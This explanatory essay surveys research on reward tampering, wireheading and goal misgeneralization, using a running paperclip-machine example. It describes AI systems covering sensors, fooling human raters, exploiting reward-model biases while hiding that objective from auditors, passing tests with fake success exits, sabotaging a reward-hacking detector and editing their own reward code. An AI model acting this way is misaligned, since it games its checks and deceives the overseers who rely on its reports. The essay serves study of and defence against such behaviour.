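The remedies for the reward function depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues spell out. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about what will happen next, although some designs can do without this. It must score the state of the world, not the version of the reward function in force at the time. These conditions can fail in practice. For example, if other people or machines can read the agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

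Hibbard's remedy also requires the reward function to read correctly, from the agent's internal state, whether the agent believes there are paperclips on the bench. Otherwise the agent may earn reward by getting into states that the function misreads. The designers therefore need to know which of the agent's internal states are about paperclips, though they no longer need to ask what a high reward is about.

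### Attaching the goal to a learned model

Defining *u* as the number of paperclips was easy in the example with the jammed wire because the table already had a column for them. Chess is similar, since designers can program the whole model in advance. Hibbard contrasts this with the physical world, which is too complex to program in advance. Designers know that the world contains paperclips, but not how the machine will come to represent them.

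The utility function therefore has to start as a specification, such as a description in words or a set of pictures. After the agent has learned its model, an algorithm searches the model for something that matches the specification. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to find a match.

More than one part of the machine's model may also match the specification. Suppose the model has one variable for the number of paperclips on the bench, another for the number of paperclip shapes in front of the lens and a third for the number in the image. If no paperclips are faked during training, all three are always equal. A specification made of pictures fits all three, since pictures show only what paperclips look like. The description "bent wire that holds sheets of paper together" fits the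 bench variable best, but only if the algorithm has already matched "wire", "paper" and "holds" to the right parts of the model.

The designers might try to look inside the model instead. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may be very hard with a neural network, because its internal states can be opaque to its builders. Someone who could read every number in the network would still need to know which ones represented paperclips, and the philosophers who disagree about the frog would also disagree about that.

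A match can also fail later, when the machine improves its model. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as confidence in state 1 would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, or it could make sure that the reward function changes to match any change in the model.

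Some changes are more drastic than a change of order. Suppose the machine begins with a model of whole objects and later replaces it with one that contains only small pieces of metal and the forces between them. The new model may predict everything better, but it has no variable for paperclips. Somebody has to decide which arrangements of metal count as paperclips, and whether to include half-bent ones, which the old model never distinguished. Petersen cites a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc on related worries about an agent's ontology, the kinds of thing its model recognises. Everitt and Hutter list ontology identification among the problems they have not solved, and credit it to Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*.

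A model may also lack the right variable because prediction never required it. Everitt and colleagues note that if training rewards a model only for predicting observations, it favors representing progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Training favors distinguishing the bench from the photograph, because the machine may see the bench again when the tape comes off. If the paperclips instead fall into a sealed bin that nobody will ever open or weigh, no future observation depends on how many are in it. Training then does not favor keeping count, and without a count the model has no variable over which to define a goal about the bin's contents. Designers can sometimes avoid this by giving reward only when it is clear that the machine has done the task, which gives the machine an incentive to weigh the bin.

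### Can a concept drift towards easy success?

Even if the designers attach the goal to the right concept, Petersen suspects that learning could still change that concept for the worse. No machine can track every detail of the world, so it must group similar arrangements of particles together and ignore the differences that don't matter. Countless arrangements, for example, look to us like the same chair. Petersen thinks that which differences matter ultimately depends on the machine's goals. But a machine that learns which groupings help it achieve its goals may also learn ones that only make it look as though it is achieving them, a danger he calls very like wishful thinking.

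Suppose the machine can choose between a narrow grouping, which separates steel paperclips from paper cut-outs of the same shape, and a broad one, which counts both as paperclips. Making forty steel paperclips requires good wire, which feeds properly 90% of the time, but the machine can always cut forty shapes out of paper. Its best plan has an expected score of 36 under the narrow grouping and 40 under the broad one. If it keeps whichever grouping gives the higher score, it will adopt the broad one and make paper cut-outs instead of steel paperclips.

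Designers don't have to let the machine choose its concepts in this way. Hibbard's agent adopts the model *q* that best explains its history *h*, which is the one with the highest

*P*(*h* | *q*) *ρ*(*q*),

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability of the history if the model is right, and *ρ*(*q*) is a prior that favours shorter models. The formula doesn't include how much utility the agent could expect under each model. If paper shapes tear when the gripper lifts them and steel ones don't, the narrow grouping predicts this and the broad one does not.

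Petersen's worry still applies to a machine with limited memory. Such a machine has to leave out some accurate details, and a rule based only on prediction may keep the flicker of a lamp and drop the difference between steel and paper. To prevent this, the designers would have to tell the machine which details matter for the goal, and they would need a test other than the machine's own score. Petersen presents the drift as a suspicion and doesn't describe a system in which it has happened.

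### Letting the machine learn the utility function

If the designers can't write down the right utility function, they could let the machine learn it. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that uses its experience to assign probabilities to many utility functions, then maximises their probability-weighted average. Suppose the paperclip machine assigns 80% probability to a function that counts paperclips and 20% to one that counts images of them. Making paperclips is worth 36 under either function. Covering the lens is worth 0 under the first and 38 under the second, so its average is 7.6. The machine would cover the lens only if it assigned the image function a probability above about 95%.

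The machine needs some standard for changing these probabilities. Petersen describes Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose fixed goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. The machine may revise its estimate of those values without changing its goal. Petersen objects that proposals of this kind leave much of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to specify the standard in a form that people can control and a machine can work with.

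*Value learners & wireheading* argues that Dewey's agent cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule for updating its utility function is part of an abstract calculation, not a physical part that it could rewire. But an agent can still influence the evidence it will receive. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that learns the true utility function from its rewards. It is two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1 and one-third confident that losing is worth 1, and a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If it loses on purpose while forcing its reward sensor to read 1, the reading will fit only the hypothesis that losing is worth 1, so it will become certain that losing was good. It cheats because it expects a value of 1 from doing so and 0 from a neutral position.

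Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing an action only if two predictions agree. For each state the action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward it will actually receive and the reward it should receive, given its present opinion of what is valuable. In the chess example, the first prediction gives a forced reading of 1 a probability of 100%, but the second gives it only one-third, so the rule forbids the trick. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program tries not to lose. Everitt and Hutter compare the rule to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should tell you that it is there, but deciding to look shouldn't make you any more confident beforehand.

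They also tested the rule in a simulation with twenty states, each combining a situation with an intact or altered reward sensor. The reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule restricted the other agent to states with an intact sensor.

The rule is less reliable if the agent considers the hypothesis that reported rewards are valuable in themselves. As Everitt and Hutter acknowledge, this hypothesis fits every reward the agent observes, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Suppose the paperclip machine starts out 99% confident in the paperclip function and 1% confident in the image function. A visitor leaves a photograph in front of the lens. The machine knows that the bench is empty but receives a reward of 40. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the agent assigns zero probability to any utility function whose value for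 a state differs from the reward observed there. The machine therefore becomes certain of the image function after one accident. From then on it may tape up photographs itself, because both of its predictions for a covered lens are 40.

Everitt and Hutter exclude such accidents by assuming that the reward signal is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They consider this natural because people who train machines assume that the reward they send is the one that arrives. They also suggest that the troublesome utility functions may have too little prior probability to matter. Both points are reasonable for a camera on a quiet bench, but less reassuring for one that runs for years in a busy workshop.

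### Keeping the concept on the strawberry

Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty in his strawberry example, where the labels match the button press more closely than they match the fruit. He suggests three ways to make an AI learn the intended concept, the simplest of which is to keep its plans as close as possible to the events that people labelled as positive. If User1 bought every training strawberry at one supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand there. The paperclip machine would likewise use the usual wire and bend it in the usual way.

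This remedy doesn't require anyone to settle which concept the AI has learned, because making a plastic strawberry and building a robot to press the button would both be quite unlike a trip to the supermarket. But it also keeps the machine from using a cheaper wire or a better way of bending it. The designers also have to define what makes two events similar. A plastic strawberry from the same supermarket resembles the training cases in most respects, and only someone who already knows that the fruit is what matters can tell that the difference is important.

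Another approach is for the AI to ask whether people meant strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries. Tests with real objects always favour the button, so the AI would have to describe the possible concepts in words or show a hypothetical object in detail from several views. User2 might press the button for a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, but she would say no to a picture of it coming out of a mould. For this to work, the AI has to translate its concepts into words or pictures that people understand. It also has to report what it believes, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues raised about the guarded diamond. Another limitation is that people can only answer questions the AI thinks to ask.

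The most specialised suggestion is to limit how far downstream the concept may reach. The AI would learn a simple, direct relation between what is on the pedestal and the labels, which the algorithm would keep from passing through the AI's model of User2 or of the button. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could start on this with modern machine learning, but he worries that the best predictor of the labels will still involve User2. If the AI can't use its model of her, it may describe the object in ever more complicated terms until the description contains an implicit model of what she would accept, so that its concept of "strawberry" still includes plastic ones.

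He lists several possible countermeasures. An algorithm might detect when the strawberry concept starts to include facts that belong to User2, or it might penalise the AI for storing facts about her anywhere except in its model of her. The AI's causal model might also be too coarse for such facts to go unnoticed in it. The designers could also cap the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough. A cap would stop the concept from growing to fit the plastic strawberries, but it could also stop the AI from learning something true, such as that some ripe strawberries are white.

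Yudkowsky also describes a toy test of such remedies. It needs a stand-in for User2 who sometimes makes systematic mistakes, and the AI must be able to press the labelling button directly. After training, the test might introduce new patterns in the labeller's behaviour, or new ways to reach the button, to imitate an AI becoming more capable.

The test-beds already discussed have some of these features. The agent in the grid world with fake diamonds can alter what the reward function sees, but its reward comes from a program, not from a labeller who makes mistakes. The measurement-tampering datasets of Roger and colleagues contain many regular fakes, but no agent acts in them. In a complete test, an algorithm would train on labels that count some plastic strawberries as real, then be placed within reach of the button. It would succeed only if it still fetched real strawberries. The experimenters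 would also have to check that it knew what the button did, since it might otherwise leave the button alone out of ignorance.

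## What do trained systems pursue when the signal and the object come apart?

Hibbard's and Dewey's agents choose their actions with a formula, so their designers know where to look for the goal. Engineers who train a neural network by reward write a reward function instead, and training produces a policy made of millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The reward function may be about pixels while the policy's goal is about something else, or the policy may have no goal.

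### How a reward changes a policy that never sees it

Many systems learn by a policy-gradient method. The policy takes an observation *o* and gives each possible action *a* a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*), where θ stands for the weights. The machine picks an action according to these probabilities, and the learning process then changes the weights by

Δθ = α *G* ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*).

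The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make the chosen action more likely, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. *G* is the return, which adds up the rewards that follow the action and counts later ones for less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives it as

*G*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …

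Suppose the paperclip machine has a single weight θ and two actions, bending wire and standing idle. The probability of bending wire is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), which starts at 50%. The machine bends wire, and a reward of 40 arrives two steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81 × 40 = 32.4. With a learning rate α of 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.162 and the probability of bending wire rises to about 54%.

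The number 40 appears only in the calculation that changes the weight. The policy's input is the camera image, so the machine could complete its training without observing its reward. Designers can include the reward among the observations, as Ring and Orseau did, but the method doesn't require this.

A reward of this kind therefore works by strengthening whatever in the network made bending wire likely, not by giving the policy an instruction to follow or misinterpret. What gets strengthened could be a response to the sight of loose wire, a plan to fill the bench or a plan to get a high number, and the update formula does not distinguish between them.

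### Will the agent want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from this mechanism that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A paperclip machine that gets a lot of reward is therefore a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers an empty bench and a reward of 40 to forty paperclips and a reward of 0.

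Turner's main example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the agent works, the activity in its network probably concerns rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens rules such as "grab rubbish when it is in the middle of the view". Later the agent learns that the button has this effect. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, because it has never acted to get a press and training has never strengthened a tendency to do so. An agent that cares about putting rubbish away even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

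One objection is that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, which few people aim to do. The example shows that selection for something need not produce an agent that aims at it. It doesn't show what a particular machine will aim at, and Turner doesn't claim it does.

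Another objection is based on theorems that guarantee some learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward. One such method, value iteration, estimates a value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would spread from state to state until the agent set off to get it. Turner answers that real agents don't meet the theorems' conditions. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a real one leaves most actions untried, possibly including taping up a photograph.

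Turner's argument counts against the number reading of the agent's goal, but it doesn't favour the paperclips over images of them, because both accompanied every reward on the honest bench. He allows exceptions. If someone eats pizza because she expects it to be rewarding, the reward strengthens that way of thinking, and the same could happen in a machine. He advises designers to keep the button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, since an early accidental press would make another more likely. He accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, would pursue reward, but he doubts that real training approaches it. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's rival view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

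On the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen replied to Turner with the example of an agent that plays one new video game after another. The agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever delivers that observation. Similarly, a chatbot that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence about its goal could gain by tampering with the microphone. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

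Like the example itself, this reply is weaker for a machine with a single job, which doesn't need further evidence about its goal. Treating a score as evidence also doesn't make the score the goal, just as the father who read his daughter's letters did not want letters. Part of the dispute is about wording, since Cohen thinks that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same program. He and Turner do disagree about how often training produces a program that pursues one idea of success without ever considering the others.

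Cohen doesn't think evolution is a good guide to this. Evolution can test a change only in people who live with it, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough for it to respond to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on simulated cases, including ones where the usual signs of success are misleading. The paperclip machine could therefore encounter thousands of simulated photographs before it saw a real one. But if the simulation copies the existing reward function, each photograph gets a reward of 40, and the training teaches the machine to use photographs.

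In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes distinguishes a planning agent's reward function from its value function, which is its learned estimate of how good a plan is. The agent uses the value function to choose what to do, and the reward function is applied only afterwards, to correct that estimate for next time. For example, an addictive drug would bring someone a high reward, but if she fears addiction, her value function rates the plan badly and she never takes it. Some people take medicines such as naltrexone, which Byrnes compares to editing one's own reward function to agree with one's values.

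In *Reward button alignment* (2025), however, Byrnes expects that an agent whose reward comes from a button on the wall will generally want someone to press it, like a person who has had a few doses of the drug. This is consistent with the earlier claim, which concerns an agent that knows the drug only by description. A paperclip machine of this kind might reject the photograph for years and then prefer it after a single accidental use.

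### Goals about the feedback itself

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They say a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, so a reflex to bend any wire in view would not count.

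"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" gives three reasons why an unwanted goal might correlate well with reward. If supervisors often give reward because they hold false beliefs, a policy can get more reward by being convincing than by being right. A policy may also become fixed on the physical process that delivers the feedback, and learn a "feedback-mechanism-related" goal such as maximising the number that a supervisor records. Or some feature of the environment may happen to correlate with reward. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training may repeatedly reinforce the pursuit of resources. In the workshop, false beliefs would favour images that convince an inspector, fixation on the mechanism would lead the machine to maximise the recorded number, and a learned pursuit of resources might lead it to hoard wire.

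A better reward function would reduce the influence of supervisors' mistakes, but it would not prevent fixation on the feedback mechanism, because tampering with the feedback can earn a high reward whatever the function was meant to encourage. Ngo and colleagues conjecture that a future policy could acquire this fixation by first exploiting errors in its feedback, which would strengthen a tendency to reason about how the feedback works. The policy would need what they call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as what its supervisors want and can check. They also warn that a capable model may understand what its developers wanted without adopting it as a goal, because training selects for low error and simplicity.

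Language models are a harder case for Turner than his rubbish-collecting agent. That agent learned to care about rubbish before it knew anything about buttons. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and training before it receives its first reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen, as with the pizza. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not tried to analyse what this earlier training changes.

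### Which causes of its own survival could an agent value?

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a behavioural selection model to help compare these possibilities. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the central question is which cognitive patterns lead to actions during training that do most to get those patterns selected. A cognitive pattern here is anything in the network that drives behaviour, from a habit to a long-term plan.

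The model extends the reward chain beyond the number to the weight changes the number causes. If those changes favour a pattern, the pattern will still influence the machine after training, and that influence may be a means to something else. An agent could value any of these steps.

In the model, three kinds of pattern would do well. Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence leads to, such as long-term power, and keep their influence as a means. Kludges are collections of aims that mostly come earlier in the causal chain leading to influence and happen to work well together in training, such as hard-coding the expected answers to a test and flattering the user. If all three kinds are as well adapted to training as possible, they behave the same way there.

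Redwood Research also distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One pursues reward on the current episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. Another pursues the return on its current action. A third pursues influence that lasts into deployment, even if it has to give up reward. The first two goals are the same when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, but they can differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the machine can have either 20 now and nothing at the next step, or nothing now and 30 at the next step. Waiting gives the larger total, but the return on the current action is only 15, compared with 20 for taking the reward now.

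The number reading is therefore close to several others, and Redwood Research sees no reason to think that reward is the most likely goal among them. Each of these goals is simple and applies in every situation, so training can strengthen it everywhere. A schemer must also reason that reward is worth having only because it serves a later purpose, and this extra step may weaken if training never uses it.

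Some of these goals should lead to different behaviour in what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers give an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it so. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, but one that wants to stay in use should not, because the developers may then decide not to deploy it. The AI may not believe the developers, though. If they train it not to fail the test, it may learn to distrust such offers while still wanting reward as much as before.

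According to the follow-up post, the model leaves out how an AI's motives may change when it reflects on them, which might matter most. The post also predicts that AIs will probably influence each other's motives once they can communicate and remember more. The model is therefore more useful for listing the goals that could survive training than for predicting which of them a particular AI will later have.

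### Cheating that earned reward in training

Early experiments built the shortcut into the training environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small garden in which an agent earns reward for tomatoes that appear to be watered. If the agent steps on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, even while the tomatoes dry out. The learning algorithms tested there found the bucket and earned high rewards while tending the garden badly.

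Watered tomatoes cause the sight of watered tomatoes, just as paperclips cause images of paperclips. The result rules out a policy that aims only at watered tomatoes and knows what the bucket does. It doesn't show whether the agent pursues the sight or the reward, because the bucket supplies both. The agent may also have no goal beyond reaching the bucket's square. It had stood there many times in training and received reward each time, so a habit of walking to that corner would explain everything it did.

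Work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences produced a similar result the same year with a simulated robot hand. People watched the robot through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. As Ngo and colleagues recount, it learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball. As before, the ball affects the camera's view, which affects the supervisor's opinion. The robot's behaviour fits the goals of producing a certain view, convincing the supervisor and getting a high number, but not the goal of grasping the ball. It also fits a learned movement with no goal behind it, because a robot can repeat a movement that a supervisor once rewarded without having any idea of a supervisor.

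*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) placed the gap between signal and object closer to the learner. In this simulated three-dimensional world, feedback passes through blocks whose positions encode it, and the agent can push the blocks. The agent can therefore change even a perfect supervisor's verdict before it reaches the learning process. In a companion paper on "decoupled approval", Uesato and colleagues found that ordinary agents learned to tamper with the blocks. This rules out both the task and the supervisor's real judgement as what such an agent pursues. It could still be pursuing an arrangement of blocks or a high number.

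Their remedy relies on how the policy gradient assigns credit. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks for feedback on the other. Suppose a paperclip machine is equally likely to choose making paperclips and tampering. If it tampers, the feedback is high whichever action it asked about, so the updates towards the two actions cancel out on average. If it makes paperclips, the feedback reflects the supervisor's real opinion, which favours making paperclips. Over many rounds the policy therefore moves towards making paperclips. This works only if tampering raises the feedback for both actions equally and its effect doesn't last into later rounds. Because the method changes which action receives the credit, it works without anyone having to decide what the reward is about.

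### A world that changes after training

If a shortcut is available only after training, past reward for using it can't explain what the agent does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere after training, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

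This experiment separates two correlated features, the coin and the end of the level. They aren't two links of one causal chain, because the end of the level never caused any reward. The result is evidence against the coin being the agent's goal, and also against reward being its goal, since an agent that wanted reward and knew where it came from would have stopped for the coin. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea described a similar game with a star, Cohen objected that a sensible agent would try both possibilities and keep whichever one earned reward. He added that in some of these experiments the agent probably can't do this, because it no longer sees any reward. He expects agents that commit to one of two indistinguishable goals to be limited in what they can do.

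More varied training is a good remedy when the features are correlated. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common when they moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels. In those levels the reward depended on the coin, so ignoring it lowered the agent's reward. Varied training has the opposite effect when the features are links in one causal chain, as paperclips and their images are. Unless somebody corrects the reward, rounds with a photograph over the lens teach the machine that photographs earn reward.

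In another of Langosco's environments, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, the agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Because collecting a key comes before opening a box, the agent had settled on something farther from the reward signal than its designers intended, like a paperclip machine that keeps stockpiling wire. The photograph, by contrast, is closer to the signal than the paperclips are. The result is evidence against either opened boxes or the reward number being the agent's only goal. Theories that expect learning always to favour the step nearest the reward do not predict this.

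### Language models and the people who judge them

Developers often train language models with a reward model that has learned from people's ratings. The reward model's score is meant to reflect people's opinions of an answer, which are in turn meant to reflect how good it is. Ngo and colleagues cite language models that frequently produced text that the reward model scored very highly but people rated poorly. They also describe experiments on examples with consistently false labels. Small models tend to ignore the false labels and answer correctly, while larger ones pick up the pattern and produce more falsehoods. Yudkowsky similarly feared, in the strawberry case, that a more capable learner would be better able to fit its teachers' mistakes.

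Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether a model would pursue a goal about the reward model in cases where it had never been rewarded. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers and kept the other five for testing. The model exploited those five as well, though its training had covered them only in the documents.

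The biases separate giving a helpful answer from getting the high score it usually leads to. People who ask for a vegetable soup don't want chocolate in it, so the model's behaviour does not fit a goal of giving people what they asked for. The five test biases also rule out an explanation that the early experiments left open, that the model had learned a collection of 47 separate habits, because those habits would have produced nothing unusual in the test cases. The model also wasn't just repeating what had earned reward, since exploiting those five biases had never earned any.

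Simplicity may help to explain the result. If each habit takes 20 bits to specify, 47 of them take 940 bits. The rule "do whatever reward models are said to like" refers to things the model has already learned from the documents. Even if the rule takes 100 bits, it is far shorter than the list, and it covers the other five biases at no extra cost. (These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many bits either takes in a real network.)

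The result doesn't show why the model follows the rule. The model may be aiming for answers that reward models would rate highly, or for the reward itself, with high ratings as a means. It may also be acting out what the documents taught it about how a model like itself behaves. Telling the model that the current reward model dislikes chocolate could help separate these explanations. A model aiming for high ratings or reward would leave the chocolate out, while one acting out a role might keep putting it in. Separating ratings from reward would require a case in which a high rating brings no reward and the model knows this.

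Marks and colleagues deliberately gave the model this objective about the signal to test whether auditors could find it, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such an objective. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective, then gave the model to four teams who did not know what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered it. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily.

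### The same reward with a different lesson

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) chose programming tasks with known weaknesses from those the company had used to train its real models. They gave a model information about how to exploit these weaknesses, through documents or instructions. One trick was to exit the program with the status code for success before any test could fail. The model learned to use such tricks and collected reward for programs that did not work.

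A working program normally passes the test, and passing the test earns the reward. The model used tricks to pass tests without writing working programs, so working programs were not its goal in these tasks. More surprisingly, the model also behaved badly when it had nothing to gain. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and when it worked on the code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases. Neither a desire to pass tests nor a desire for reward on the current task explains this behavior.

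MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented such tricks as acceptable. The model still used them more than 99% of the time, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward function and the tricks were the same in both versions but the resulting policies were different, so whatever the reward was about, its content did not pass directly to the agent. Turner's account fits this result quite well. A policy that uses a trick because its instructions allow it follows a different rule from one that uses the trick against its instructions, and the reward strengthens whichever rule the policy followed.

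Tricks of this sort manipulate the test's verdict without tampering with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on increasingly serious ways to cheat, beginning with flattery, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited that code in well under 1% of trials. A strong and general desire for a high reward number should have produced far more tampering, at least if the model recognised the opportunity and did not expect punishment. The few cases that did occur show that a model can progress from other kinds of cheating to reward tampering without being trained to tamper.

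### Why cheating doesn't reveal the goal

A policy that exploits a signal may want the signal, something the signal brings, or nothing in particular. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several motives that could all produce reward hacking, including a desire for reward, a desire to appear successful, a kludge of narrower aims, and a long-term plan that requires scoring well for now. The motive matters because it affects later behaviour. A capable policy that wants reward will look for new ways to get it whenever its circumstances change, while one that learned a set of narrow tricks in training is unlikely to invent new ones.

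A model's stated reasons are helpful but not decisive evidence of what it is pursuing. If it writes that a grader will probably check a certain file, it may want the grader's approval, or it may be using the grader as a guide to what the task requires, as a student might use a marking scheme. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. That interest fits either motive, and it also fits a plan that needs a good score for some other purpose. A model may also leave out its real reason. Ngo and colleagues cite a study in which language models noticed a pattern in their examples, such as the correct answer always being "A". The models followed the pattern to wrong answers and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned it.

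Even when a system isn't deceiving anyone, its behaviour can be a poor guide to what it pursues. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. They then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it, but it reached the goal 98.9% of the time. An observer might conclude from the moves towards the key alone that the model wanted keys, or miss the key's effect entirely by looking only at the final squares.

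Arghal and colleagues add that failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may be pursuing a goal but lack the skill to reach it. They therefore also trained probes on the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps distinguish an agent that is mistaken about where the goal is from one that is not pursuing it, but it does not by itself show which of the things on the map the agent is pursuing.

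A test for the paperclip machine would have to rule out ignorance in a similar way. The engineers would first establish that the machine can predict the effects of tape, of the injected image and of a change to the reward number. They would then switch learning off and offer it choices it had never met in training. One choice would be between forty paperclips in a sealed room with a reward of 0 and an empty bench with a reward of 40. Another would be between a perfect image of paperclips with a reward of 0 and a blank image with a reward of 40. If the machine chose the empty bench and then the blank image, its choices would fit neither the hypothesis that it pursues paperclips nor the hypothesis that it pursues images of them. It could still be pursuing the reward number itself or the continued use that a high number usually secures. To distinguish between these, the engineers would have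 to offer it a high reward that was certain to get it scrapped.
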